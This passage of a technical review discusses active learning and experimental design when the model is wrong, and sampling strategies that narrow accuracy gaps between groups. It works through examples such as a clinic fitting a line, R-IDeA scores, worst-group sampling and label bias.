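|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | x | 0.0333 |
| 10% | 10 | x − 0.017 | 0.0281 |
| 50% | 2 | x − 0.083 | 0.0125 |
| 100% | 1 | x − 0.167 | 0.0056 |

The improvement at 10% is small because nine tenths of the tests still come from the two ends. The finite ratio only limits how large the error can be. Every line is at least 1/8 away from the curve at some age, so the upper bound from misspecification amplification is 10 × (1/8)², or about 0.16, far above the actual error.

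The random tests are more useful afterwards, when the clinic can weight them and use them to detect the misfit. Of 1,000 tests, about 100 would be random, and about 50 of those would fall in the middle half of the age range, where the line predicts 0.21 too much on average. That average error is three standard errors from zero.

Random draws from a skewed pool reproduce its skew. If group B makes up half of the target distribution but 2% of the pool, its target-to-pool density ratio is 25 before any selection. Drawing 10% of the sample at random then guarantees only that the target-to-sample ratio is at most 250.

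### Three parts of the target error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, an early version of *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, ask what else a good sample needs. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best-in-class predictor and f̂ for the rule that training returns. They split the target error into three parts:

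$$R_{\text{target}}(\hat f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]}_{\text{cross term}}$$

All three averages are over the target distribution. The misspecification part does not depend on the data. The estimation part measures how far the trained rule is from the best available one, whether because of chance or a skewed sample. The cross term is positive when the two errors tend to point the same way.

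The earlier example of two groups and one line shows how the cross term works. Group A has x = 1, group B has x = 3, and the true function is x². The best line is 2.8x, and the line fitted with 2% of the data from B is 1.31x.

| | Misspecification | Estimation | Cross term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.24 | 2.22 | −5.36 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.36 | 19.97 | +5.36 | 25.69 |
| Target average | 1.80 | 11.10 | 0 | 12.90 |

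For B, the best line predicts 0.6 too little and the skewed fit predicts another 4.47 less, so the errors add up. For A, the best line predicts 1.8 too much, and the skewed fit cancels most of that. The cross term therefore lowers A's error and raises B's by the same amount.

The cross term averages to zero here because the class contains every line of a given form, so the product of the best line's errors and any change the class allows averages to zero. Other classes lack this property. In the construction with only two rules, where training picked f_bad over a rule that was nearly right everywhere, the target error of 0.24 is the sum of 0.01 from the better rule's own error, 0.152 from the gap between the two rules, and 0.078 from the cross term. The cross term adds about a third of the total because the better rule's error and the gap have the same sign.

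### Where a new label helps

Agreement between the two errors raises the target error, yet Tang and colleagues look for places where they agree when they choose what to sample. Their reason is an upper bound in which the same product appears with the opposite sign:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\hat f)\le C\left[B^2+O\!\left(\frac{\log|F|}{n}\right)-k\,\hat A\right],\qquad \hat A=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)(\bar f-f^*)\big]$$

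C is the largest density ratio, B is the largest distance between f̄ and the truth, and k is 2 if Â is negative and √3 otherwise. Â is an average over the training distribution, while the cross term is an average over the target distribution.

The clinic example shows why it matters where new tests are done. The fitted line y = x lies 1/6 above the best line at every age. Between ages 0.21 and 0.79 the best line is itself too high, so the two errors have the same sign and add up. Testing a patient in that range pulls the fitted line down towards the best one. At the two ends the best line is too low and the errors cancel, so the fitted line is exactly right. More tests there only keep the line where it is, which is wrong for everyone else. Tang and colleagues call data from places where the two errors have the same sign "de-amplifying", because training on them counteracts the effect of the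 wrong model.

The term "de-amplifying" is easy to misread. Tang and colleagues define de-amplifying regions as those where the best rule lies between the truth and the fitted rule, so the errors there add together. But in one caption, they describe these errors as partly offsetting each other.

The bound supports the idea less than it seems to. With unlimited data, Â cannot be positive, because the trained f̂ fits the training data at least as well as f̄ does. The bound is then at least CB², a bound that already follows from the argument of Amortila and colleagues. It also requires a finite density ratio, but the ratio is infinite for a design with only a few test points. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the ratio and leave open how tight the bound is.

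### Representative and de-amplifying scores

Expected information gain does not depend on which patients the clinic will use the model for. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring the information that a label gives about predictions instead of parameters. This steers selection away from data that matter little for those predictions, but the calculation still relies on the model. With the clinic's linear model, the new score would also keep selecting the two ends of the age range, because tests there would most improve predictions at every age if the truth were a line.

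Tang and colleagues multiply the information gain by a term for representativeness. Let h be the set of cases selected so far. The score, which they call R-I, is

$$\text{R-I}(x)=\mathrm{EIG}(x)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h\cup\{x\},\,d_{\text{target}})}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,\,d_{\text{target}})}\right)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two samples are. It compares how close points are within each sample with how close they are across the two. Unlike the density ratio, it stays finite when the sample misses part of the target.

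Suppose testing a middle-aged patient would give 0.5 bits of information and reduce the discrepancy by 25%, while testing an old patient would give 1 bit and reduce it by 5%. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the clinic tests the middle-aged patient. With λ = 0.25, the scores are 0.41 and 0.76, so it tests the old patient.

A second score, R-IDeA, adds a factor for de-amplification:

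$$\text{R-IDeA}(x)=\text{R-I}(x)\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|\hat f(x)-g(x)|-\tau}{\kappa}\right)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Tang and colleagues set κ to 1. Nobody knows the best-in-class predictor before collecting the data, so a second model, g, stands in for it. g is trained to minimise its squared error on the labels collected so far, plus a penalty wherever its prediction comes within τ of f̂'s. The score favours cases on which g and f̂ disagree.

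However, the errors of f̂ and f̄ don't always have the same sign where the two disagree. Tang and colleagues present a theorem that any place where f̂ and f̄ differ by at least 2B is de-amplifying, but their proof drops the signs of the errors, and the claim is false in general. If the clinic's fitted line were y = x + 0.5, it would differ from the best line by 2/3, or 4B, at every age. The errors would have the same sign in the middle of the range but opposite signs at the two ends.

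The stand-in can also be in the wrong direction. If all the clinic's labels come from the two ends and τ is 0.1, a line 0.1 above y = x fits the labels as well as a line 0.1 below it, but only the lower one is closer to the best line than y = x is. It is safer to treat the extra factor as a reward for testing where two plausible models differ.

### Three simulated experiments

Tang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing cases: at random from the target distribution, by information gain alone, by R-I and by R-IDeA. They knew the truth in each experiment and deliberately gave the model the wrong form.

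| Experiment | Truth | Assumed model | Cases selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², for x from −4 to 4 | Straight line | 10 |
| Source location | Signal from two hidden sources, with a background level of 0.4 | The same formula, with a background level of 0.1 and other wrong constants | 30 |
| Drug concentration | The body absorbs a drug at one rate | 60% of the drug enters at one rate and the rest at a quarter of it | 10 |

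In the polynomial experiment, even the best line has an average squared error of about 5.7, and a line fitted only to the two ends has an error of about 34. Over 20 runs, R-IDeA had the lowest error, and R-I also beat both random sampling and information gain alone. Giving R-IDeA the true best line instead of the stand-in g made little difference. When Tang and colleagues fitted a quadratic, which can represent the true function, all the rules ended with similar errors, however unrepresentative their samples were.

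In the source experiment, the task was to choose where to measure the signal to find the sources. In the drug experiment, the task was to choose when to take blood from each patient in turn, within a day of the dose. R-IDeA again had the lowest error in both.

R-IDeA's samples were also the least representative of the four in the source and drug experiments, and less representative than R-I's in the polynomial experiment. In the source experiment, the errors of R-I and of information gain alone rose slightly as their samples became more representative. These results suggest that error depends on more than how closely the samples resemble the target.

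Box and Draper's design makes the finding less surprising. Testing only at ages 0.21 and 0.79 gives an infinite density ratio yet leads to the best line, while a sample with 10% random tests has a ratio of 10 and leads to an error five times as high. A sample only has to match the target in the respects that affect the fit. For lines, the cross term is zero on the target, so in the polynomial experiment R-IDeA can only have done better by ending closer to the best line.

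But the true function determines which respects affect the fit. If it were y = x³ over the range −1 to 1, tests at −0.58 and 0.58 would give a slope of 0.33, while the best slope is 0.6. A sample that resembles the target in every respect gives the right answer whatever the true function is, so representativeness is a safeguard when that function is unknown. The experiments by Tang and colleagues are consistent with this. When they added a cubic term to the polynomial and set λ to 0.25, which gives representativeness little weight, both of their rules did worse than random sampling.

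The results also depend heavily on the settings. In the drug experiment, R-IDeA with λ = 0.25 did worse than random sampling and R-I. With λ = 0.5 it beat R-I only when τ was 0.5, and with λ = 1 it beat both for every τ, most clearly when τ was 10. In the source experiment, however, λ = 1 was the setting that did worse than random sampling. A clinic could not tell which settings suit it, because it would not know the truth. Tang and colleagues leave the choice to future work. Their method's advantage over random sampling also shrank as the model became more wrong, possibly because they kept τ fixed.

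### Moving back towards uniform sampling

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, let the data decide how much to trust an uncertainty score. Their aim is to estimate a quantity for a whole population, such as an average or the slope of a regression line, rather than to train a predictor. A separate model f predicts the outcome for all n people, and researchers observe the true outcome of person i with probability π(xᵢ). For an average, the estimate is

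$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)+\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\right)$$

where ξᵢ is 1 if they observe the outcome and 0 otherwise. As in active testing, the known probabilities keep the estimate right on average, and a bad f only makes it noisier. Apart from a constant, its variance is 1/n times the average of e(x)²/π(x), where e(x) is the typical size of f's error at x. The danger therefore lies in people for whom f makes large errors but appears certain.

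Suppose groups A and B are the same size, f typically errs by 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B, and the budget covers 10% of the people. The table gives the average of e²/π if the uncertainty score is right and if it swaps the two groups.

| Sampling rule | Score right | Score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (10% of each group) | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| In proportion to the score | 0.90 | 3.78 |
| Halfway between the two | 1.01 | 1.91 |

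The halfway rule keeps about three quarters of the gain when the score is right and avoids three quarters of the loss when it is wrong. This is random mixing again. Li and colleagues also consider a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities. They choose the position between the rules by minimising the estimated variance. Because their estimate of e may also be wrong, they minimise the largest variance over all error estimates within a set distance of it. Increasing this distance moves the rule closer to uniform sampling, because the worst case adds error where the sampling probability is lowest.

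The researchers prove that, if the estimated position converges to the best one, the variance with enough data is no higher than under either uniform or score-based sampling. They tested the method on a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging, on the relation between age and income in Californian census data, and on text labels from the language model GPT-4o. Following the score alone often did worse than uniform sampling when they had little data for estimating the errors. The robust rule was essentially never worse than either. The result depends on how much doubt the researchers allow for. They set this by cross-validation, but they do not know the best way to choose it.

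The census task resembles the clinic's, since income is unlikely to follow a straight line in age. The method still finds the line with the lowest average error for the population, because everyone has a known chance of selection. But that line can be much less accurate for one group than for another, as in the two-group example.

### How far the guarantees reach

A clinic that trusts its straight-line model will become more certain of a wrong answer as it gathers data. After 1,000 tests at the two ends of the age range, its 95% interval for the loss of kidney function at the middle is 0.47 to 0.53, but the true loss is 0.25. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* proves more generally that when the model is wrong, the designs ranked as most informative can do harm by producing confident but incorrect conclusions. The usual principle that a more informative experiment is at least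 as good as a less informative one then fails. Information measures designed for wrong models, such as expected generalised information gain, also break such principles.

Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, observes that most theoretical guarantees for active learning assume little label noise and a simple model class. He removes the noise assumption by letting the classifier abstain, with a controlled penalty, on cases it cannot decide. The algorithm then no longer needs to label cases whose outcomes are nearly random, and the number of labels it needs can fall exponentially, including for neural networks.

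Abstention helps with uncertainty that the model can detect. In Dasgupta's example of the missed cluster, the model is confident about the group it gets wrong, so it may not abstain there.

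## Choosing samples to narrow gaps between groups

The selection rules in the previous section are designed to find the line that is best on average, which may still predict badly for some groups. A modeller who wants to narrow the gap can label more people from those groups. She may not need a special rule for this, because those groups should contain many of the uncertain cases that uncertainty sampling picks.

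### What uncertainty sampling does for a neglected group

Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, tested this on artificial images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue. In one dataset, one colour was rare for both letters. In the other, each letter mostly appeared in its own colour, so a network could do fairly well by looking at colour alone. The researchers labelled a tenth of the images and then measured the accuracy gap between the colours in percentage points.

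| How they chose the images | Gap when one colour was rare | Accuracy | Gap when colour went with the letter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 88.5% | 10.7 | 87.2% |
| Equal numbers of each colour | 2.4 | 90.7% | 10.3 | 86.9% |
| By expected information gain | 2.1 | 94.1% | 3.6 | 91.7% |

Sampling by expected information gain narrowed both gaps and raised accuracy without using group labels. Balancing the numbers of red and blue images barely helped in the second dataset, probably because most of the a's were still in one colour. The figures are averages of only three runs.

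Branchaud-Charron and colleagues built these datasets to exclude wrong labels, noise and misspecification. The problem for the rare colour was too little data, which more labels can fix. The clinic's misspecified line was a different case, because the clinic, using the same rule, never tested the middle-aged patients for whom the line was wrong.

Uncertainty sampling also needs a model that is actually uncertain about the rare group. A network learns to separate the outcomes in its training data and may discard every feature that doesn't help with this. If a rare group differs from everyone else only in such features, the network represents its members like the majority and predicts their outcomes with the same confidence. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, give the network a second task, which is to predict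 whether each case belongs to an under-represented group. To do this, it must keep the features that set the group apart. Let h(x) be the network's representation of a case, β the weights of the added output, and o(x) how much more common x is in the rare groups than elsewhere. They prove that, up to a constant,

$$\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \ge \frac{1}{\lVert\beta\rVert}\left|\log\frac{o(x_1)}{o(x_2)}\right|$$

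If x₁ is ten times as common in the rare groups as elsewhere and x₂ is a tenth as common, the logarithm of the ratio between these two figures is 4.6, so the network cannot represent the two cases identically. On datasets of census incomes and toxic online comments, the extra task led several selection rules to pick more cases from rare groups and improved the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. The method needs group labels for the training data, or estimates of them based on the network's cross-validation errors. Its theory also assumes that the model class contains the best possible predictor.

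The region over which a sampling rule measures uncertainty can determine which group benefits. Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, trained networks to outline the left caudate, a small structure deep in the brain, on synthetic MRI scans. The caudate had an added distortion only in Group 1. Each run started with 10 labelled scans and added four at a time, up to 86. When the rule averaged the network's uncertainty over the whole scan, it mostly added scans from Group 2, although Group 1 was harder to outline. When it averaged only over a region around the predicted caudate, it favoured Group 1. Danaee and colleagues suggest that variation elsewhere in the scan may have swamped the uncertainty at the edge of the caudate in the whole-scan average.

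They then multiplied the local uncertainty by a group weight. To get the weights, they measured how many standard deviations each group's accuracy fell below the overall average and applied a softmax function to these numbers. If one group is half a standard deviation below average and the other is half a standard deviation above, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so scans from the weaker group score 2.7 times as high as equally uncertain scans from the stronger group. At the end of labelling, the disparity between the groups was 75% lower than with whole-scan uncertainty when the distortion was strong, and 86% lower when it was weak. The unweighted local rule reduced the disparity by nearly as much.

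However, random sampling often gave the best overall accuracy, and a gap can shrink partly because the better-performing group does worse. When the researchers trained on 126 strongly distorted scans from Group 1 alone, instead of 63 from each group, the gap almost vanished, mostly because Group 2 did worse. Accuracy, measured as the overlap between the predicted and true outlines (1 is perfect), rose from 0.88 to 0.89 on Group 1 and fell from 0.93 to 0.88 on Group 2.

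### Sampling from the group that is worst off

A modeller can also measure each group's error and direct the labels accordingly. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, do this in a loop:

1. Measure the current model's average loss on each group, using labelled comparison cases kept for this purpose.
2. Draw a new labelled case from the group with the highest loss.
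3. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that case, and return to step 1.
4. After the last round, average the parameters from all rounds.

In the two-group example, the line starts at the slope of 1.31 that came from data with 2% B, and each adjustment moves the slope by 0.02 times the gradient of the loss. B has the higher error at first, so the first three draws come from B and raise the slope to 1.92, 2.31 and 2.56. A's error is then higher (2.42 against 1.77 for B), so the next draw comes from A and lowers the slope to 2.49. Near 2.5, a case from B raises the slope by about 0.18 and a case from A lowers it by about 0.06. The algorithm therefore ends up drawing about three A cases for every B case, the mix that gives both groups an error of 2.25.

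Group DRO reaches the same slope by reweighting a fixed dataset, whereas sampling also adds new cases.

For convex losses, such as squared loss with a linear model, Abernethy and colleagues prove that after T rounds the expected worst-group error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g R_g(\bar\theta_T)\Big]\le \min_{\theta}\max_g R_g(\theta)+\frac{WL}{\sqrt T}+2e$$

Here θ̄ is the averaged parameter, W is the largest distance the parameters could move from their starting point, L is the steepest gradient of a group's loss, and e is the largest error in measuring a group's loss on the comparison cases. The result compares the fitted model's worst-group loss with the lowest that any model in the class can achieve, and it does not require the class to contain the true model.

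The bound is conservative. If the slope can range from 1 to 3 and starts at 1.31, W is 1.69 and L is 36, and the bound requires about 370,000 rounds to guarantee a worst-group error within 0.1 of the best. The term e depends on the smallest comparison set, so the algorithm can still misjudge which group is worst off if one group has few labelled comparison cases.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict hospital readmission from 101,766 diabetes records, divided into five age groups. Worst-group sampling gave lower test error than ordinary training for the two oldest groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's error fell while the errors of other groups typically rose. The results were similar to those of Diana and colleagues' method, which refits the whole model in every round. Worst-group sampling also helped the worst group when the model was a small neural network,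 which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

Always sampling the group with the highest measured error has a weakness. If a group's measured error is too low by chance, the modeller stops sampling that group and may never find the mistake. Shekhar and colleagues therefore add an allowance for uncertainty to each group's measured loss. In the simplest version, the computer samples the group with the highest value of

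$$U_g=\text{measured loss}_g+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_g}}$$

where N_g is the number of cases drawn from the group and c is a constant that the modeller sets. Suppose c is 0.5, A has a measured loss of 0.20 from 400 cases and B has 0.18 from 25. The scores are 0.225 for A and 0.28 for B, so the next draw comes from B. Each round draws two cases from the chosen group, one for training and one for measuring the loss.

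In simulations with two groups, the rule without an allowance often got stuck at the wrong mix. Shekhar and colleagues' rule found the best mix, as did worst-group sampling with 10% of its draws made at random. For a family of simulated problems with linear classifiers, Shekhar and colleagues prove that the excess worst-group error falls roughly as 1/√n with n samples, and that no sampling method can do better in general.

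They also trained networks to recognise gender in photographs of faces. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14% of the data, and the worst-off group's accuracy was higher with adaptive sampling than with sampling groups equally or in their natural proportions. In a similar test with clothing images, their rule took most of its samples from the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, T-shirts and shirts, and pullovers and coats.

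### When the worst-off group can't improve

Shekhar and colleagues divided the people in the census income data into white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women. With enough data, every sampling scheme reached about 80.5% accuracy for white men, the group with the lowest accuracy. A logistic regression trained only on white men does no better, so sampling more of them could not raise this figure. The adaptive rules still kept sampling mainly white men, although other groups would have gained from more data.

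The ceiling could come from noise in white men's incomes or from the simplicity of logistic regression. If the model is too simple, a richer one might raise the ceiling, but no sampling rule can.

Shekhar and colleagues propose tracking whether a group's accuracy is still rising. They compare every pair of accuracy measurements over time, count how often the later one is higher and subtract how often it is lower. Groups with a rising trend get a higher score. In a simulation where one group's accuracy rose quickly but had a low ceiling, this raised the other group's accuracy by 4 percentage points and left the worst group's accuracy about the same.

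Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing a share p of the cases from the whole population and the rest from the group with the highest error. This amounts to minimising a mixture of the worst-group error and the average error, with weight p on the average. It limits how much of the sampling budget goes to a group whose error stays high however much data is drawn from it, but the modeller has to choose p.

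### What another case is worth, and what it costs

Cai and colleagues go further and ignore the current ranking of the groups. They estimate how much the next case from each group would improve the predictions for every group, and divide by the cost of obtaining it. In their example, a researcher has 1,000 dollars to label satellite images for a model that detects deforestation in four countries. An image costs 2 dollars in country 3 and 1 dollar elsewhere. Performance in country k is

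$$M_k=\sqrt{\sum_j \gamma_{kj}\,n_j}$$

where n_j is the number of images from country j. The coefficient γ is 0.3 for images from any other country and 1 for a country's own images, except in country 2, where its own images count for only 0.5.

| Images from countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Performance in 1 | In 2 | In 3 | In 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 200 (equal numbers) | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
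| 133, 467, 133, 133 (equal performance) | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 500, 0, 0, 500 (highest average) | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Equalising performance means spending almost half the money in country 2, where an extra image improves the model least. The allocation with the highest average buys no images there, yet country 2 does better than it would with equal numbers, because it benefits from 1,000 images of other countries. But both country 2 (17.3 against 18.8) and country 3 do worse than under equal performance, so a researcher who cares most about the worst-served country should still prefer equal performance. The example shows that taking costs and shared learning into account can raise the average a great deal, but the modeller still has to decide who should benefit.

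In practice nobody knows these curves in advance, so the researcher buys data in small batches. Starting from 200 images of each country, another dollar raises the four performances by a total of 0.050 if she spends it in country 1 or 4, by 0.038 in country 2 and by 0.025 in country 3. She would spend it in country 1 or 4 and then estimate the gains again. Cai and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure finds the best allocation if extra data always help, with diminishing returns, and if data from one group do not change the value of another group's data. In random simulations where data did change each other's value, the procedure still came very close to the best allocation.

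They also simulated polygenic risk scores, which use many genetic variants to predict disease. They fitted separate models for people of European and African ancestry, and measured performance as the average net benefit per person of treating those at high risk. Between the smallest and largest training sets, performance rose from 0.16 to 0.45 for European ancestry and from 1.69 to 2.31 for African ancestry. Worst-group sampling always chose people of European ancestry, even when more data from them had almost stopped helping, and so missed much larger gains for people of African ancestry. The lower performance for European ancestry came from the simulation's settings, whereas real scores have tended to work worse for people of African descent.

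The greedy procedure might not suit a misspecified model that all groups share, because the theorem assumes that extra data never make predictions worse. In the example where one line is fitted to both groups, adding cases from A makes the predictions for B worse.

Cai and colleagues note that some training sets, such as records of people's encounters with the police, cannot responsibly be expanded. The same worry applies to investigating welfare recipients or to a lender's bounded exploration, because a rule that samples the worst-off group also places the greatest burden on that group.

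### Data that teach less about a sensitive attribute

Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026), in *FairBED*, define fairness as a property of the dataset rather than the model. They imagine a fair world in which a target quantity θ, such as income, is unrelated to a sensitive attribute φ, such as sex. A dataset is unfair to the extent that someone would learn a relation between the two from it. They measure this by the coupling, which is how much information φ would add about θ for someone who already has the data. They also measure leakage, which is how much the data reveal about φ.

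A dataset can have coupling without leakage. Suppose θ and φ are each plus or minus with equal probability, and the data reveal only that they have the same sign. The data give no information about φ alone, so the leakage is zero. But learning φ would then reveal θ, so the coupling is one bit.

The selection rule maximises

$$R=\mathrm{EIG}_\theta-\beta\,I$$

where EIG_θ is the expected information gain about the target, β sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the coupling, the leakage or their sum. If a label would bring 0.3 bits about the target and a penalty I of 0.1 bits, its score is 0.2 with β = 1 and −0.7 with β = 10. A negative score means that it would be better to collect nothing, and the modeller can use it as a signal to stop.

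Hedman and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population, census incomes and student graduation. They trained random forests on 200 labels for the artificial population and 400 for each of the other two. The table shows results for the sum of both penalties. The group effect is the average change in the predicted probability when the modeller switches only the recorded group.

| Task | Accuracy, random data | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 10 | Group effect, random data | Group effect, β = 1 | Group effect, β = 10 |
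|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial population | 72.9% | 68.6% | 65.5% | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| Census income | 82.9% | 75.6% | 66.6% | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Student graduation | 81.9% | 77.8% | 65.0% | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

In the census task, half of the people had high incomes, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The strongest penalty halved the model's improvement over a coin toss, compared with training on randomly sampled data. Most of the reduction in the group effect had already come at β = 1. Raising β to 10 lowered accuracy by another 9 points and reduced the group effect by a further 0.005.

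A model that has learned less about income will also have learned less about how income relates to sex, so lower accuracy may explain part of the drop in the group effect. Hedman and colleagues therefore also compared the penalised data with random datasets of different sizes that gave the same accuracy. With a penalty on coupling alone, the group effect was lower by up to 17% on the artificial population, 26% on census incomes and 33% on graduation. The benefit is real but much smaller than the table suggests. On the artificial data, the group effect also fell for a neural network and boosted decision trees, neither of which was used to choose the labels.

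The method is not designed to make predictions equally accurate for both groups, and none of the measures in these tests compares accuracy between groups. In the two-group example, the outcome is x² for everyone, so knowing a person's group does not help predict the outcome once x is known. The data would therefore count as free of coupling even if only 2% of the cases came from B, even though the line would then predict far worse for B than for A.

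### Comparing answers on behalf of several groups

Groups can also prefer different answers from a language model. Developers often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give the answers people prefer. A method that gives everyone the same mixture of answers may please the majority and disappoint a smaller group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that responds to users' group memberships, where a user can belong to several groups. With ten groups, learning a separate mixture for every combination could require 1,024 mixtures. Their algorithm instead keeps one mixture per group, combines the mixtures for the user's groups, and updates them after that user makes a single comparison.

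The aim is that, within each group, no fixed mixture of answers should beat the policy by much in such comparisons. Each group's benchmark is its own best mixture, so the method doesn't chase a group simply because it dislikes every available answer. This is closer to the excess-error criterion than to worst-group error. If T is the number of users and p_g is a group's share of them, the largest margin by which a fixed mixture could win shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

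$$\sqrt{\frac{Q}{T\,p_g}}$$

With m candidate answers, Q is m(m − 1)/2 if the algorithm picks the pair of answers at random, and m − 1 if it draws one answer from its current policy and the other at random from the rest. For ten answers that is 45 against 9, so the second, active method needs about a fifth as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The active method chooses which answers to compare but not which users to ask, so a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users still requires a hundred times as many users overall as a guarantee for the whole population.

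In a test with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues trained on one simulated comparison per person and evaluated the result on held-out ratings. They measured distortion, the average rating a group would give its best fixed mixture divided by the average rating it gives the policy's choices. The worst group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups. The group's average rating for the policy's choices was therefore about 93% of its rating for its best mixture, instead of 78%.

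Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. The guarantee about ratings is therefore weaker when people almost always choose their favourite, however slight the preference. The guarantee uses a parameter for how reliably choices follow ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, the upper bound on distortion is 1.31 when the parameter is 2 and 5.0 when it is 10. No method can improve on this worst case when group membership gives no information about preferences. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the policy is allowed to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

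### When more data point to the wrong group

Worst-group sampling relies on recorded outcomes to decide who is worst off. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes accurate labels, and that with biased ones the model can reproduce the bias. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied what happens to adaptive sampling in that case. They write Ỹ for the recorded label and Y* for what the modeller really wants to predict, and define label bias as a mismatch that differs between groups:

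$$P(\tilde Y=Y^*\mid G=g)\ne P(\tilde Y=Y^*\mid G\ne g)$$

Such a mismatch can arise in several ways. A hospital may use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, although Black patients in the United States have often received less care for the same needs. A device may be less accurate for one group. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The people who label the data may also share a prejudice.

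Under-recorded outcomes can mislead a sampling rule. In a hypothetical group of 100 women, 30 have the outcome of interest, but the data record it for only 10. A model that predicts "no" for every woman appears 90% accurate but is actually 70% accurate. If the model is 80% accurate for men, whose labels are correct, worst-group sampling would draw its new samples from men, even though the model is less accurate for women.

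Li and colleagues found this pattern with five ways of selecting cases, including random sampling, uncertainty sampling, worst-group sampling and a rule that looks for labels likely to reduce a gap between groups. In one experiment with the census income data, they created "true" labels by changing randomly chosen women from low to high earners until women had the same rate of high earners as men. They started with 10 recorded labels and added up to 200. With the rule that tries to reduce the gap, the model appeared more accurate for women than for men, and the apparent gap narrowed as labels were added. Measured against the true labels, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. The apparent gap in how often the model found high earners had closed after about 80 labels, when someone might be tempted to stop sampling, but the true gap kept growing.

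The second experiment used 1,471 posts from Twitter, some of them in African American English. Annotators sometimes mark terms as offensive when the community that uses them does not consider them so. With uncertainty sampling, the gap in accuracy between posts in African American English and the other posts seemed to shrink towards zero, but it grew when accuracy was measured against more careful labels.

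Both experiments are deliberately severe. For each post, the researchers used the label from the annotator whose accuracy differed most between the two kinds of post. In the census experiment, they randomly changed some women's labels, so no input can identify which labels they changed, and part of the model's error for women is unavoidable. The experiments therefore show that adaptive sampling can widen a gap while appearing to close it, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary data.

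Better sampling cannot detect label bias, because the bias depends on what the modeller wants the label to measure. The recorded incomes correctly show who earns more than $50,000 a year, but they are biased as a measure of whose skills deserve that much.
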